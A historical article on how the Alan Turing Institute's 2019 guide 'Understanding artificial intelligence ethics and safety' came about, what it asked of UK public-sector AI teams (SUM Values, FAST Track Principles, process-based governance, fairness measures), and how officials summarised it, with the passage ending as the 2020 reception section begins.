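# Origins of the Alan Turing Institute's 2019 guide "Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety"

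## Why the UK government wanted guidance on AI ethics, 2017 to 2018

*Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* is a guide of nearly 100 pages to designing and using artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly in the public sector. The ethicist David Leslie wrote it, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published it in June 2019. The institute's partners were two government bodies, the Government Digital Service and the Office for Artificial Intelligence. On 10 June 2019 they published a wider collection, *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector* (the AI Guide), which also covers how to judge whether a project needs AI and how to plan and manage an AI project. The ethics part of the AI Guide is a summary of Leslie's text. The UK government's print edition includes an instruction to consult the full version when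 putting the recommendations into practice.

### The industrial strategy and its new bodies

The policy behind the guide was initially about economic growth rather than ethics. In October 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti completed an independent review of how to grow the UK's AI industry. Most of their *Recommendations of the review* (2017) dealt with data, skills and research, but one concerned the government's own use of AI. They advised the government to draw on the Government Digital Service (GDS) and data experts in other departments to prepare the public sector for AI and spread best practice. They also recommended that the Alan Turing Institute become the national institute for AI as well as data science, and that it work with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, on a framework for explaining decisions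 that organisations make with AI. Hall and Pesenti therefore gave both GDS and the Turing a role from the start, but did not ask either for a general text on ethics in public bodies.

Ministers took up the economic case a month later in the UK government's *Industrial Strategy White Paper*, a plan for raising productivity. The white paper named four "Grand Challenges", global changes in which ministers thought the country could lead: AI and data, clean growth, the future of mobility and the ageing society. It cited an estimate that AI could add £232 billion to the UK economy by 2030, and called on business, researchers and government to invest in AI, encourage its adoption and "set standards in secure, trusted use of data".

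The AI Sector Deal, an agreement between government and industry, followed in April 2018 and provided money and institutions. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) published its terms as *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (2018). The package was worth up to £950 million from government, industry and universities, of which up to £603 million was new. For the public sector, it included a £20 million fund to help technology firms offer government "innovative solutions", and a promise to share existing work among public bodies and find out where it succeeded. These measures were meant to increase the use of AI and included little guidance for civil servants on how to run an AI project well.

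The government created three bodies in connection with the deal. The AI Council, a committee of leading figures from industry and academia, would steer the deal, and the Office for AI would carry it out. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which ministers described as an addition to the deal, would advise on the ethical use of data, including in AI.

In June 2018 the Centre was still being set up, with a newly appointed chair and an open consultation about its remit. Its planned functions seemed to suit it to writing a guide to AI ethics. The Register's *The only way is ethics* (2018) listed them as finding gaps in governance, setting best practice and advising government. The Centre's first large reviews covered online targeting and bias in algorithmic decisions, and the interim report on that work was still to come in May 2019, according to the UK government's anniversary paper,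 *AI Sector Deal* (2019). The AI Council had moved more slowly. It was originally due to meet in the second quarter of 2018. A year later it had a chair, the entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub, but had not yet held its first meeting.

That left the Office for AI and GDS, which had different responsibilities and reported to different parts of government. The Office for AI reported to two ministries, BEIS and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Sana Khareghani, a civil servant and computer scientist, became its head in May 2018. *Computer scientist to lead government's AI office* (Research Professional News, 2018) reported that she was to draw up a plan for each part of the deal and decide how to measure progress. The office's mission was to promote the uptake of AI across the economy, and its list of work, reproduced by the trade body IAB UK, puts ethics and governance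 under making AI "work for people".

GDS was part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The Digital Economy Council's *Organising for Digital Delivery* dates it to 2011 and describes it as a central delivery unit. It was closer to individual projects than the Office for AI was. Central departments might need its approval before they spent money on AI, because most AI projects still counted as "novel" and so were closely scrutinised. But GDS had just lost influence in Whitehall. By June 2018, The Register noted, DCMS had taken data policy away from it. Anyone who wanted a consistent government position on AI ethics therefore had to bring together officials from three ministries.

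### The Alan Turing Institute and David Leslie

The Turing was outside government but close to it. Its founders were five universities and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder of research, and the Sector Deal listed £42 million from the council to support it. Officials had been discussing data ethics there almost since it opened. In a UK government blog post of December 2015, one official described presenting a draft ethical framework for data science at a workshop at the "newly founded" institute. In March 2016 the Turing and the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford, brought policymakers and researchers together for a summit on data science in government. Margetts (2016) wrote up the summit in *Alan Turing Institute and OII*.

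Helen Margetts, a political scientist who studies digital government, directed the Oxford Internet Institute from 2011 to 2018. On 9 May 2018 the Turing launched its Public Policy Programme, a research programme for governments, with her as director. The institute's announcement, *OII's Professor Helen Margetts to lead new programme* (2018), said the programme aimed, among other things, to develop ethical foundations for the use of data in policymaking. Margetts gave her reasons in the announcement, saying that AI could be "technically daunting for government" and could bring new moral dilemmas and bias. The Turing's Data Ethics Group was already involved in advising DCMS on the new Centre.

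Her colleague Cosmina Dorobantu was a policy fellow in June 2018 and deputy director of the programme by autumn 2019. Within a month of the launch, the two argued in *Digital power needs an ethical perspective* (2018) that governments had to resolve the ethical dilemmas of data-intensive technology as well as get the algorithms right. So the programme's leaders had taken a public position on the subject some months before the government began the study of its own AI use that led to the AI Guide.

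Leslie was Ethics Fellow in the programme. According to his profile at the BMJ Research Forum, he had taught at Princeton's University Center for Human Values, and before that held appointments in Yale's programme in Ethics, Politics and Economics and in social studies at Harvard. At Princeton he took part in a research collaboration in 2017 and 2018 on ethical dilemmas in the governance of AI. He also held fellowships at Boston University and, in the academic year in which the guide appeared, at an ethics centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In keeping with this background in philosophy, he took the guide's moral vocabulary from bioethics and human rights, whereas a team of civil servants might have started from the standards for digital services.

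### The 2018 Data Ethics Framework

Government already had some ethical guidance for people who work with data, and Leslie designed his guide to "complement and supplement" it. The Cabinet Office minister Matt Hancock had published a first version, the *Data Science Ethical Framework*, as a draft for comment on 19 May 2016. GDS spent much of the next year and a half improving it with data scientists, academics and civil society groups. In June 2018 Hancock, by then Secretary of State at DCMS, launched its replacement, the *Data Ethics Framework*. A later government table lists the replacement as the joint work of DCMS and GDS.

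The audience was broad: statisticians, analysts and data scientists, but also policymakers and operational staff. DCMS and GDS asked a team to go through the framework together before it began designing a project, and to come back to it whenever the way it collected, stored, analysed or shared data changed. There were seven principles. A team had to:

- start from a clear user need and a public benefit;
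- know the relevant laws and codes of practice;
- use data in proportion to the need, and no more than the minimum;
- understand the limitations of the data;
- follow robust practices and work within its own skills;
- be open about its tools, data and algorithms, and accountable for the work;
- plan how people would use the results responsibly, and how they would monitor and evaluate them.

A workbook turned these principles into questions for data practitioners, data governance specialists and people who knew the service or policy to answer together. Their answers would shape a plan for carrying out the project and reducing its risks. UKAuthority's *Seven principles come with workbook and consultation* described the workbook as a place to record ethical decisions. Leslie would later ask for much more detailed documentation of this kind.

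Machine learning had only a small place in the framework. The term refers to systems that get better at a task through experience, for example by finding patterns in past cases. In June 2019 it appeared once on the framework's main page, at one end of a range of data science techniques that started with "traditional analytics". The principles on the page mostly concerned how much data to use, which laws applied to it and what weaknesses it had. The page did not explain how to measure whether a model treats some groups worse than others, or how far a team should be able to explain a prediction to the person affected. The 2016 version had included a principle headed "Create robust data science models", but its nearest counterpart in 2018 was about robust practices and staying within one's skillset.

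The framework did give these problems some attention. The Register's report on the launch mentions material on algorithmic bias, fairness and transparency. It also describes a section for officials who buy analytics instead of building them, with questions to ask the vendor about what data trained the algorithm, how interpretable it is, and whether anyone other than the supplier can assess its performance. These are good questions, and Leslie's guide returns to most of them, but a buyer would still have lacked a way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

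Later documents fit this reading. The UK government's *Data Ethics Framework* glossary, compiled for a later edition, takes several definitions from the 2018 framework but its definition of machine learning from the 2019 AI Guide, presumably because the 2018 framework had no suitable one. In December 2025, officials announced in the government's *Building trust in data and AI* that they had expanded the framework to cover AI and algorithmic technologies.

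The 2018 framework also had a more basic weakness. Before revising it in 2020, GDS found that there was "little awareness" of it across government, as Computer Weekly's *Government updates data ethics framework* reported. A specialist supplement on AI could fill gaps in the framework's content, but it could not do much for teams that had never heard of the framework.

### Evidence of demand

The government's interest in AI was growing quickly over these years. In *Rethink government with data science and AI*, a set of slides from late 2019 or after, Dorobantu counted the announcements on the government's news website that mentioned data science or artificial intelligence. There were 15 in 2015, 38 in 2016, 126 in 2017 and 271 in 2018, an eighteenfold rise in three years. Some of the increase must come from the industrial strategy itself, since the government would have issued press releases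 about its Grand Challenge and Sector Deal. The count shows that ministers and departments were talking about AI far more than before, but not how many systems they were building or whether anyone was asking for ethical advice.

The slides also report that 70 public sector organisations had approached the Public Policy Programme for help, including 13 government departments, nine local authorities and eight police forces. Some of these requests were technical, and some may have arrived after the guide was published. Few departments had much expertise of their own. Of 13 that Dorobantu listed, nine had fewer than ten employees who described themselves on LinkedIn as data scientists in October 2019. LinkedIn will have missed some people, but a department with so few data scientists was unlikely to have an ethicist as well.

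The best evidence from before the guide comes from Essex. *Updating the Data Science Ethical Framework* (2017), by Government Digital Service staff, describes their work with Essex County Council, which was exploring whether linked personal data, with names replaced by codes, could predict risk early enough for services to step in. One prototype concerned domestic abuse. Liz Ridler, who led the work at the council, asked whether predicting who was at high risk would label people who had not experienced abuse, and might even cause outcomes that would not otherwise have occurred. She also asked which choice was ethical, since not sharing the data could allow preventable harm.

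GDS presented the Essex project as a success for the 2016 framework, and it partly was. The checklist helped the Essex team talk to its partners and look for bias, and the team combined several sources of data because one alone might give a skewed sample. But Ridler had asked whether to make such predictions at all, and a check on data quality does not answer that. A House of Commons committee raised related concerns in *Algorithms in decision-making*. It warned that incomplete data and narrow development teams could lead to discrimination, and wanted safeguards against bias to be a critical part of the new Centre's remit.

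Dorobantu described the same kind of dilemma in an interview with Trendall (2019) for the magazine *Civil Service World*. She said policymakers were increasingly bringing the Turing ethical questions as well as technical ones. She gave the example of local authorities that, after years of budget cuts, had too few social workers to identify children at risk and were looking to use machine learning instead. She said such an algorithm could be written, though there was debate about how accurate it could be, but the more important question was "whether you should write that algorithm in the first place". In a council, the person who had to answer that question was usually the IT system's administrator, who she did not think was in a position to do so.

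The interview appeared on 18 October 2019, four months after Leslie's guide, and Dorobantu was speaking for the programme that had produced the guide. She named no councils and did not say when the requests had begun, so her account is weak evidence about what prompted the work. The Essex case makes her account more persuasive, because a council had asked GDS much the same question almost two years earlier, before the Public Policy Programme existed.

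## From the AI review to publication, November 2018 to June 2019

### The AI review

The Chancellor, Philip Hammond, announced the AI review on 29 October 2018. The UK government's *Budget 2018* (2018) gave the Office for AI and GDS the task of finding new uses of AI, automation and data "to drive public sector productivity and wider economic benefits". Their results would go into an innovation strategy led by the Cabinet Office. The original brief did not include questions like Liz Ridler's in Essex, about whether a public body should make a prediction at all. The same list of measures did include some ethics work, but ministers gave it to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

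The Government Digital Service's (GDS) *Technology innovation in government survey* of August 2018 found plenty of activity across central and local government, much of it "uncoordinated and fragmented". GDS planned to publish a first innovation strategy in spring 2019, which left only about six months for the review.

Margot James, the digital minister, described the review's purpose more fully in *Margot James' speech at the Government Innovation Conference*, which the government published on 27 November. The review would find out where AI had the most potential across government and where departments could gain most by investing together. James agreed with critics that departments needed to understand AI better, and said ministers did too. She pointed to the new Centre when she discussed ethics. She did not mention the Alan Turing Institute.

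Officials had already advertised for outside help. Their tender notice of 22 November, on the procurement site Contracts Finder (2018), describes the job as a review "to surface best practice AI adoption to transform government activities". Bids closed on 19 December, and two days later the work went to Advanced Skills Initiative Limited, a London company better known as ASI Data Science. The award notice on Contracts Finder (2019) gives a value of £250,000 and a term of 3 January to 31 March 2019. Tussell's procurement database entry, *A review to surface best practice of Artificial Intelligence adoption in government* (2019), names DCMS as the buyer and gives an awarded value of £219,000; the reason for the difference is unclear. The company already had government customers, and James had mentioned in her speech the technology it developed with the Home Office to detect terrorist propaganda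 videos.

The review ended in April 2019, and ministers published its findings in June in the UK government's *Government Technology Innovation Strategy* (2019). The reviewers saw promise in using AI for inspections and fraud detection, and for spotting patterns in large amounts of text to help departments improve their services. They also suggested it could triage information, for example by rejecting incomplete forms or sending enquiries to the right place.

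They found many obstacles. Plenty of projects had reached the pilot stage but few had gone into full operation, partly because teams had no money to maintain their models. Departments lacked a clear way to share funding, which discouraged them from working together. They had no consistent way to share data either, and their data science tools differed. Poor management had left errors and gaps in the data, and unclear ownership made it harder to share. Departments also tended to overlook the need for technical skills beyond data science, such as building databases and large processing systems.

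These findings are about money, skills and data. One obstacle in the strategy touches on ethics. Teams hesitated to share data because of privacy and security, and were reluctant to experiment with data-heavy technologies because they did not always feel able to use them "in a safe and consistent manner". But ministers presented this as something they knew in general and did not attribute it to the review. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, later described the review in similar terms in *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), listing a "cross-government AI adoption review" among the government's efforts to encourage the use of AI.

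GDS and the Office for AI published the AI Guide with a foreword by three ministers: James, science minister Chris Skidmore and Minister for Implementation Oliver Dowden. The ministers said the review had shown that leaders across the public sector could benefit from a better understanding of the technology, its opportunities and its limits, and that delivery teams needed more specific guidance on projects with an AI component. They said they had worked with the Turing on "additional guidance" on ethics because government had to "practice what we preach" and lead in the safe and ethical use of AI, but they did not claim that the review had found a demand for this guidance.

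### Who wrote what

GDS and the Office for AI led both the review and the AI Guide, and GDS seems to have supplied most of the people. At the end of their January 2020 print edition, GDS and the Office for AI list the review's delivery team as Jacob Beswick and Sébastien Krier from the Office for AI and ten people from GDS. Official descriptions of who was in charge vary a little. James had expected the Office for AI to lead, with GDS working alongside it. According to the UK government's progress report *AI Sector Deal One Year On*, however, GDS was commissioned to deliver the review, which fits the list of names better. The list covers the review team, not the people who wrote the guide, so it cannot settle who drafted which chapter.

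Nobody from ASI Data Science is on the list. On 7 February 2019 the company changed its name to Faculty, and in the announcement Faculty (2019) said it had been appointed "to run" the review. Every official account gives that role to GDS, the Office for AI or both. On the day of the launch, Faculty (2019) described the AI Guide as "powered by Faculty". It said it had first looked for the best opportunities for government to invest in AI, then provided guidance for heads of department and technical leads, drawing on its experience of more than 300 commercial projects. According to Faculty, Dowden had said that morning at CogX, a technology festival in London, that government had developed the guide in partnership with the company.

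The contract confirms that Faculty worked on the review, though the short description in the notice does not mention a guide. Ministers were vaguer in print. Dowden referred in the strategy to "external expertise from the sector", and the foreword to the AI Guide mentioned best practice from commercial and public organisations. Faculty was advertising itself in both announcements, but its account of June is believable. It covers only the practical advice, and the practical chapters include details that a data science firm would know well, such as the software platforms that a team should have experience with. But GDS had its own data specialists, and it is not clear how much of the wording came from Faculty.

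The ethics part came from the Turing's Public Policy Programme. *Using AI in the public sector* (2019), a University of Southampton notice of 13 June, credits the programme separately from the two government bodies. Leslie states in the guide that the programme alone supported the work and that public funds pay for all of the programme's research. The government therefore appears to have received the ethics guidance without a contract, although it bought Faculty's help under one. By Leslie's account, no technology company paid for the text.

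Leslie seems to have written the guide, or at least revised it, to accompany the government's AI Guide. He tells project teams that "including a primer on AI ethics with the Guide" will give them the concepts and tools they need. He does not explain what "the Guide" is, but he almost certainly means the AI Guide. The print edition of the AI Guide also cites Leslie. Its chapter on planning a project has a footnote to his pages on fair data where it discusses data quality.

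The two parts treat bias differently. The chapter on managing a project puts it under safety, where governance starts with making sure that a model shows no signs of bias or discrimination. The ethics summary puts it under fairness and defines safety as accuracy, reliability, security and robustness. A single editor of the whole collection would probably have noticed this, so the partners may have worked on their texts fairly independently. The summary also has phrases such as "The Alan Turing Institute calls these", which suggest that officials, not Leslie, did at least the final editing.

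The published accounts do not show when officials approached the Turing, whether Leslie had already begun a text of his own, how he and the officials exchanged drafts, or who reviewed them. The collaboration must have fallen within the 13 months between the opening of the Public Policy Programme in May 2018 and the guide's publication. If the Turing joined only after James's speech, which does not mention the institute, Leslie had little more than six months to produce nearly 100 pages.

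### The launch

Dowden launched the AI Guide on 10 June 2019 in a speech at the start of London Tech Week. The UK government's press release, *Minister sets out plan for new technologies to transform public services*, presents it together with the innovation strategy and Spark, an online marketplace where public bodies could buy new technology. Suppliers could apply to join Spark at any time, but had to prove that their product would lead to "radical" or "disruptive" innovation. Government departments were to refer to the strategy as they prepared their plans for the next Spending Review, which sets their budgets.

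The launch was mostly about getting public bodies to use AI. Dowden said the public sector had to "pick up the pace to stay relevant" and that technologies like AI could deliver "better services for less". The press release says the AI Guide will help departments use AI ethically and safely, but it does not mention the Turing, Leslie or Faculty.

The press release gave examples of AI projects in government. The Ministry of Justice was analysing prison inspection reports to identify common safety problems, and the Department for International Development was estimating populations from satellite images. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency was searching the records of 40 million MOT tests, the annual safety checks on vehicles, for garages that did not measure standards properly. According to the case study in the AI Guide, that system gives a risk score to individual testers as well as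 garages, and the agency uses the scores to direct its enforcement officers. So at least one of the projects raised the kind of fairness question that Leslie had written about, though the press release presents it simply as a success.

Outside observers did not always notice the Turing's part either. *Government's Technology Innovation Strategy reflects political uncertainty*, a comment from the Institute for Government think tank, credits the AI Guide to the "new Office for Artificial Intelligence". The think tank was pleased that the government was looking ahead at all while Brexit took up so much of its attention.

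### The structure of the AI Guide and its editions

The AI Guide on GOV.UK, the government's website, has three groups of pages. The first, by GDS and the Office for AI, covers assessing, planning and managing AI. The second is the ethics guidance produced with the Turing, and the third is a set of case studies.

The print edition turns the guidance into five chapters, with examples spread among them:

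- *Understanding artificial intelligence* defines the main terms and warns that AI is not a general solution. A digital form, for instance, may be cheaper and more accurate than software that reads scanned passports.
- *Assessing if AI is the right solution* covers user needs, the state of the data, approval to spend money, and whether to build a system or buy one.
- *Planning and preparing for AI systems implementation* follows the usual phases of a government digital project, from research to prototype to live testing. It advises teams to build a simple model first, so that they can compare more complex ones against it.
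- *Managing your AI systems implementation project* deals with governance and has a table of common risks.
- *Understanding AI ethics and safety* is the summary of Leslie's guide.

Ethics comes last and takes up six pages. The earlier chapters touch on the subject in their advice to teams to record who is responsible for each part of a system and to consider including an ethicist. But the values and principles that Leslie set out appear only in the final chapter, which contains a small fraction of his text.

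Leslie's guide and the AI Guide came out in several forms:

| Date | Text | Form |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Leslie's guide | PDF from the Alan Turing Institute, also on Zenodo, a research repository, and arXiv, a preprint server |
| 10 June 2019 | AI Guide, with the ethics summary | Web pages on GOV.UK |
| 18 October 2019 | AI Guide | Update to the GOV.UK collection, with a new case study |
| 27 January 2020 | AI Guide, with the ethics summary | PDF editions for print and for the web |

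The guide was published in June 2019, not August. In *Back to the future* (2019), a Government Digital Service (GDS) blog post of 15 August, a member of the innovation team looks back on the June publication. In August, GDS and the Office for AI were adding to the AI Guide and working with the World Economic Forum on guidelines for buying AI.

By October, GDS and the Office for AI had logged only small changes on the collection page. They had moved the ministerial foreword and added a feedback email address and two case studies. The PDF editions have their own GOV.UK page. FE News, an education news site, lists the print version at 25 pages and the web version at 48, presumably because the print file shows two pages side by side.

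The copies on Zenodo and arXiv made Leslie's guide available to researchers as well as officials. The Zenodo copy has a permanent identifier, which makes it easy to cite. On Zenodo, Leslie describes the guide as the most comprehensive guidance to date on AI ethics and safety in the public sector. He names a Creative Commons licence that permits unrestricted use with credit to the source, but the accompanying link leads to a licence that forbids commercial use. He called the guide a "living document", asked readers for comments, and promised that a workbook with case studies and exercises would follow "shortly".

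## What the guide told project teams to do, and whom it addressed

### The intended readers

Leslie wrote the guide to assist "department and delivery leads", the managers responsible for digital projects in public bodies. A page later he addresses the whole team, calling for a "collaborative effort" between data scientists, product managers, data engineers, domain experts and delivery managers. But "you" still usually means a manager, whom he advises to consult "your technical team" about matters such as attacks on a model. On Zenodo, Leslie describes the guide as relevant to "everyone involved" in a project, from data scientists to departmental leads.

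The ethics summary published on GOV.UK in June 2019 had the same broad audience. According to Inside Privacy's *UK Government's Guide to Using AI in the Public Sector*, an article by Covington lawyers, officials meant it for "all parties involved in the design, production, and deployment of AI projects". In the January 2020 edition, GDS and the Office for AI named a narrower group, "people responsible for setting governance and/or managing risk".

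The change may have been an editing slip, as the labels seem to have moved along by one chapter. In June 2019 the label about governance and risk belonged to a different web page, the UK Government's *Managing your artificial intelligence project*. In the 2020 edition the chapter on managing a project has a label about building teams and planning. The planning chapter is for anyone "responsible for choosing technology", which would suit the chapter on assessing AI better. The UK Government's *Data ethics and AI guidance landscape* later described the audience of the whole AI Guide more simply, as public servants "deciding whether AI is the right solution".

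Leslie writes at length about the training and explanations needed by the frontline staff who use a system ("implementers") and the people whose cases it processes ("decision subjects"), though neither group is the guide's main audience. Some of this emphasis came from the Turing's work with the Information Commissioner's Office on explaining AI decisions, which included citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. He also credits the Ministry of Justice's Data Science Hub with helping him frame the guide.

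### The SUM Values

Leslie arranges his advice in three layers, from general values to specific tasks. The top layer is the SUM Values, so called because they "support, underwrite and motivate" responsible work with data. They ask a team to:

- **respect** the dignity of individuals, including their ability to make free and informed decisions about their own lives;
- **connect** with each other sincerely, openly and inclusively, and preserve human contact where technology might replace it;
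- **care** for the wellbeing of everyone the system affects, and do no harm;
- **protect** social values, justice and the public interest, including the interests of future generations.

He drew these values from bioethics and human rights. Bioethics mostly concerns the autonomy, safety, wellbeing and fair treatment of the individual a technology affects. Human rights add what everyone is entitled to under the law, such as equal dignity and a part in community life. A team that uses both can object to a system because it would hurt a particular patient or claimant, or because it would make a society less equal.

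The SUM Values are meant mainly to help a team decide whether a project is ethically permissible. They work more like prompts for a discussion than the "well-defined criteria" Leslie says they provide. He does not rank them or say how serious a conflict must be before a team should abandon its project. He asks teams to discuss how they would weigh one value against another, so two careful teams could reach different verdicts on the same proposal.

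### The FAST Track Principles

The second layer, the FAST Track Principles, covers building and using a system. Leslie starts from AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's definition of AI as making computers do things that require intelligence when humans do them. We expect people who do such things to have good reasons and to answer for their mistakes. A computer cannot answer for what it does, so the people who build and use it must do so instead.

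Two of the guide's four principles, fairness and sustainability, are qualities that a system should have. It should treat people equitably, be safe and have acceptable effects on society. Leslie calls the other two, accountability and transparency, "governing principles" because a team uses them to show that its system is fair and safe, and others use them to hold the team responsible if it is not. Accountability means that a named person answers for each step of the work and that auditors can check the records. Transparency means that the team can justify how it built the system and explain its results in plain language. Where a system uses personal data, data protection law also requires fairness, accountability and transparency.

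Leslie sets a minimum standard of fairness, which he calls "discriminatory non-harm": a system must not harm people through biased or discriminatory results. It has four parts:

- **Data fairness:** the team trains and tests the model on representative, relevant, accurate and generalisable data.
- **Design fairness:** the model has no target, input or inference that is unreasonable or morally objectionable. This covers hidden proxies, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnicity.
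- **Outcome fairness:** the results do not have discriminatory or inequitable effects on people's lives.
- **Implementation fairness:** staff have enough training to use the system responsibly and without bias. They should neither defer to it too readily nor ignore it out of distrust.

Outcome fairness is the hardest of these to pin down, because researchers have several ways to measure it. Leslie lists six. Four of them compare groups:

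- whether each group receives a benefit in similar proportions;
- whether the model correctly identifies the same share of qualifying people in each group (the true positive rate);
- whether it wrongly selects the same share of non-qualifying people (the false positive rate);
- whether its positive predictions are right equally often (the positive predictive value).

The remaining two concern individuals. One requires treating similar people similarly, and the other requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to a different group.

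Leslie warns that these measures can conflict, and that group comparisons need data on protected characteristics, which a public body may not hold. He leaves the choice of measure to the team and says they should explain it in a public Fairness Position Statement.

Sustainability has a social side, the system's long-term effect on people and communities, and a technical side, safety. A model can become less accurate when the population changes after training, or fail in new situations. An attacker can also manipulate its inputs or corrupt its training data.

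### The PBG Framework and the assessment tools

The third layer, the process-based governance framework, turns the values and principles into a work plan. For each governance task, the team sets out who is involved, at which stage they act, when they must follow up or reassess, and how they log what they did. These records go into a digital process log, along with data from the model's development. The team can show different parts of the log to different people, and withhold confidential details or anything that would help someone cheat the system. Leslie provides a template, and each team fills in its own names and dates.

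His tools follow the phases of a government digital project: discovery for research, alpha for prototypes and beta for live use.

| Tool | When the team uses it | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder Impact Assessment | Start of alpha, before launch, and at intervals during beta | Judges the effects on people and society, with public input |
| Dataset Factsheet | From alpha onwards | Records the data's origin, processing, quality and security |
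| Fairness and safety self-assessments | Every stage | Looks for risks and corrects problems |
| Fairness Position Statement | Once the chosen measure is in the model | Explains the measure to the public |
| Interpretability guidelines 1 to 3 | Planning and choice of model | Decides how explainable the system must be, and by what means |
| Interpretability guideline 4 | Design of explanations, before delivery | Fits explanations to the people who will receive them |
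| Training plan for users | As beta approaches | Prepares staff to use results with judgement |

Teams apply the SUM Values through the Stakeholder Impact Assessment. In the alpha phase, the team asks who the system will affect, which of them are most vulnerable, and whether the outcome it plans to predict is a fair measure of its real aim. If the team expects significant effects, it should open the assessment to the public. After testing the model, it checks whether its first conclusions still hold, publishes the assessment, and sets dates for a consultation and a review. Once the system is live, the team compares the assessment with what has happened. The public can therefore comment before and after launch, but the team judges its own project, and Leslie does not require an outside body to approve it.

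The Dataset Factsheet covers the team's judgements as well as technical facts. Members record why they think the data is representative, recent and sufficient, along with any unexpected problems. GDS and the Office for AI suggest creating a similar data factsheet in discovery, one phase earlier than Leslie does. Their timing seems better, because during discovery teams assess their data and may commit to using it.

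The four interpretability guidelines take up a large part of the full text:

1. **Look first at the context.** The team considers what is at stake, what explanations people in that sector expect, and how well any existing system works.
2. **Use standard interpretable techniques when possible.** These include decision trees and regression, whose workings a person can follow.
3. **Take special care with "black box" models**, whose workings people cannot follow. The team weighs the risks, checks whether extra tools can explain the results well enough, and writes an action plan for providing explanations.
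4. **Think about what people can understand.** Even a simple type of model becomes hard to follow with 10,000 variables, and an explanation that suits an engineer may mean nothing to a member of the public.

Under guideline 3, Leslie describes two tools for explaining a single prediction. LIME makes many small changes to the inputs, records how the opaque model's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results to show which inputs mattered most. SHAP measures how much the prediction changes when an input is present or absent, and averages this over every combination of the other inputs. A model with 15 inputs has 32,768 combinations, so SHAP soon requires a lot of computation as inputs are added. Neither tool is fully reliable, because LIME's explanation can depend on how widely it samples around the case, and SHAP can miss the effects of inputs that are related to each other.

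This is demanding material for a manager. Officials later complained in the UK Government's *Ethics, Transparency and Accountability Framework for Automated Decision-Making* that guidance in general could be "lengthy, complex and sometimes overly abstract". The full text also shows signs of haste. Leslie refers readers to a "Guideline 5" on delivery, but there is no such guideline. The material is probably in the next chapter, on implementation. In his acknowledgements he mentions "ambitious deadlines" in the final stages and thanks seven people who reviewed all or part of the text.

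### An illustration: flagging children at risk

Suppose a council is considering a model to flag children at risk of serious harm. The council and its figures are invented, but Leslie discusses a similar case, and Dorobantu described the same choice in her 2019 interview. In Leslie's version, the aim is to keep children safe, but the model predicts whether social workers will remove a child from home within a certain time, which is easier to measure. Its inputs might include the child's age, earlier referrals, welfare and mental health records, and any family history of violent crime.

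The council would begin with the SUM Values and the first impact assessment. Care is a reason for the project if it would find children whom social workers now miss. Respect is a reason against it if the council would be searching families' health records without their knowledge. Under Connect, the council would ask whether a score would replace conversations with families, and under Protect, whether poorer families would face more suspicion than others. The likely effects are serious, so the council should consult the public before going further. It might then decide not to build the model. Leslie's method sets a point for making that decision, which the Essex team's data checklist did not, but it gives no rule for making it.

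If the council went ahead, it would face more specific problems under the FAST Track Principles. A model trained on past removals from home would learn from social workers' decisions and could repeat their mistakes. Families who rely on public services also leave more records than families who pay privately, and so may look riskier. The council should probably choose an interpretable model, such as a decision tree, because Leslie advises against models that process social data in ways too complex for anyone to check for discrimination.

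The council would also have to choose a measure of outcome fairness. For example, two groups might each have 1,000 children, with 100 at risk in group A and 50 in group B. If the model finds 80% of the children at risk in each group, and 40% of its flags are correct in each, it treats the groups equally by both measures. But it wrongly flags 120 of the 900 children in group A who are not at risk, about 13%, and only 60 of the 950 in group B, about 6%, so an innocent family in group A is about twice as likely to come under suspicion. Unless the model makes no mistakes, the council cannot equalise all three rates while the groups' levels of risk differ, so it must decide which inequality it can defend in public.

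Under the PBG Framework, people would then have specific jobs. A data scientist and a social worker might keep the Dataset Factsheet together, while the delivery lead arranges the consultation and schedules a review for six months after launch. Each would record their work in the process log. Social workers would learn to treat a score as one piece of evidence, and every explanation they received would carry a disclaimer that the result comes from population data and does not describe the individual child's circumstances. If the system gave scores from 1 to 10, it should also show the underlying probabilities, because two children with the same score may face quite different risks.

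Leslie admits that the burden of interpretation on the social worker would be "immense". That is a practical difficulty, since the councils Dorobantu described were interested in machine learning because they had too few social workers.

A spam filter would need much less of this work. Leslie expects less effort on systems that are not safety-critical, do not directly affect people's lives and do not process sensitive data. The council could write a short impact assessment, check that the filter did not block genuine messages from residents, and give staff a way to recover them. It would still need to take security seriously, because spammers have a reason to trick the filter, and Leslie names spam filtering among the uses vulnerable to manipulated inputs. He does not offer a scoring system for deciding how much effort a project needs, so the team makes that judgement itself, and a team keen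 to proceed could underestimate the risk.

### What officials kept in the summary

In their six pages, GDS and the Office for AI kept the outline of all three layers, listing the four SUM Values, the four FAST Track Principles, the four kinds of fairness and the main contents of a PBG Framework. They kept Leslie's advice to match governance to the project but improved the example, contrasting a spam filter with a system that "identifies vulnerable children" instead of one that detects cancer in blood samples. The new example is closer to the work of many public bodies. They also replaced Minsky's definition with a practical case, a system that screens job applicants' CVs.

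Most of the method appears only in the full text. The summary has no Stakeholder Impact Assessment, Fairness Position Statement or interpretability guidelines, and the data factsheet appears only in the planning chapter. A manager could learn from the summary that a system should have no discriminatory impact, but not how to measure outcome fairness, why accountability and transparency govern the other principles, or what to do when values conflict.

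The public also has a smaller part in the summary. GDS and the Office for AI kept the duty to explain results to the people affected, but left out Leslie's advice to consult the public and publish the impact assessment before launch. They also changed the emphasis slightly, asking teams to make ethics and safety "a high priority" rather than "a first priority", as Leslie does.

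## How the guide was received, revised and joined by newer guidance, 2020 to 2026

### Praise and criticism from the Committee on Standards in Public Life

Eight months after the launch, the Committee on Standards in Public Life examined Leslie's guide closely. The Committee looks after the Seven Principles of Public Life, which apply to everyone in public office, from elected politicians to police officers. Chapter 3 of its report *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*, published on 10 February 2020, assesses the guidance then available to public bodies that use AI.

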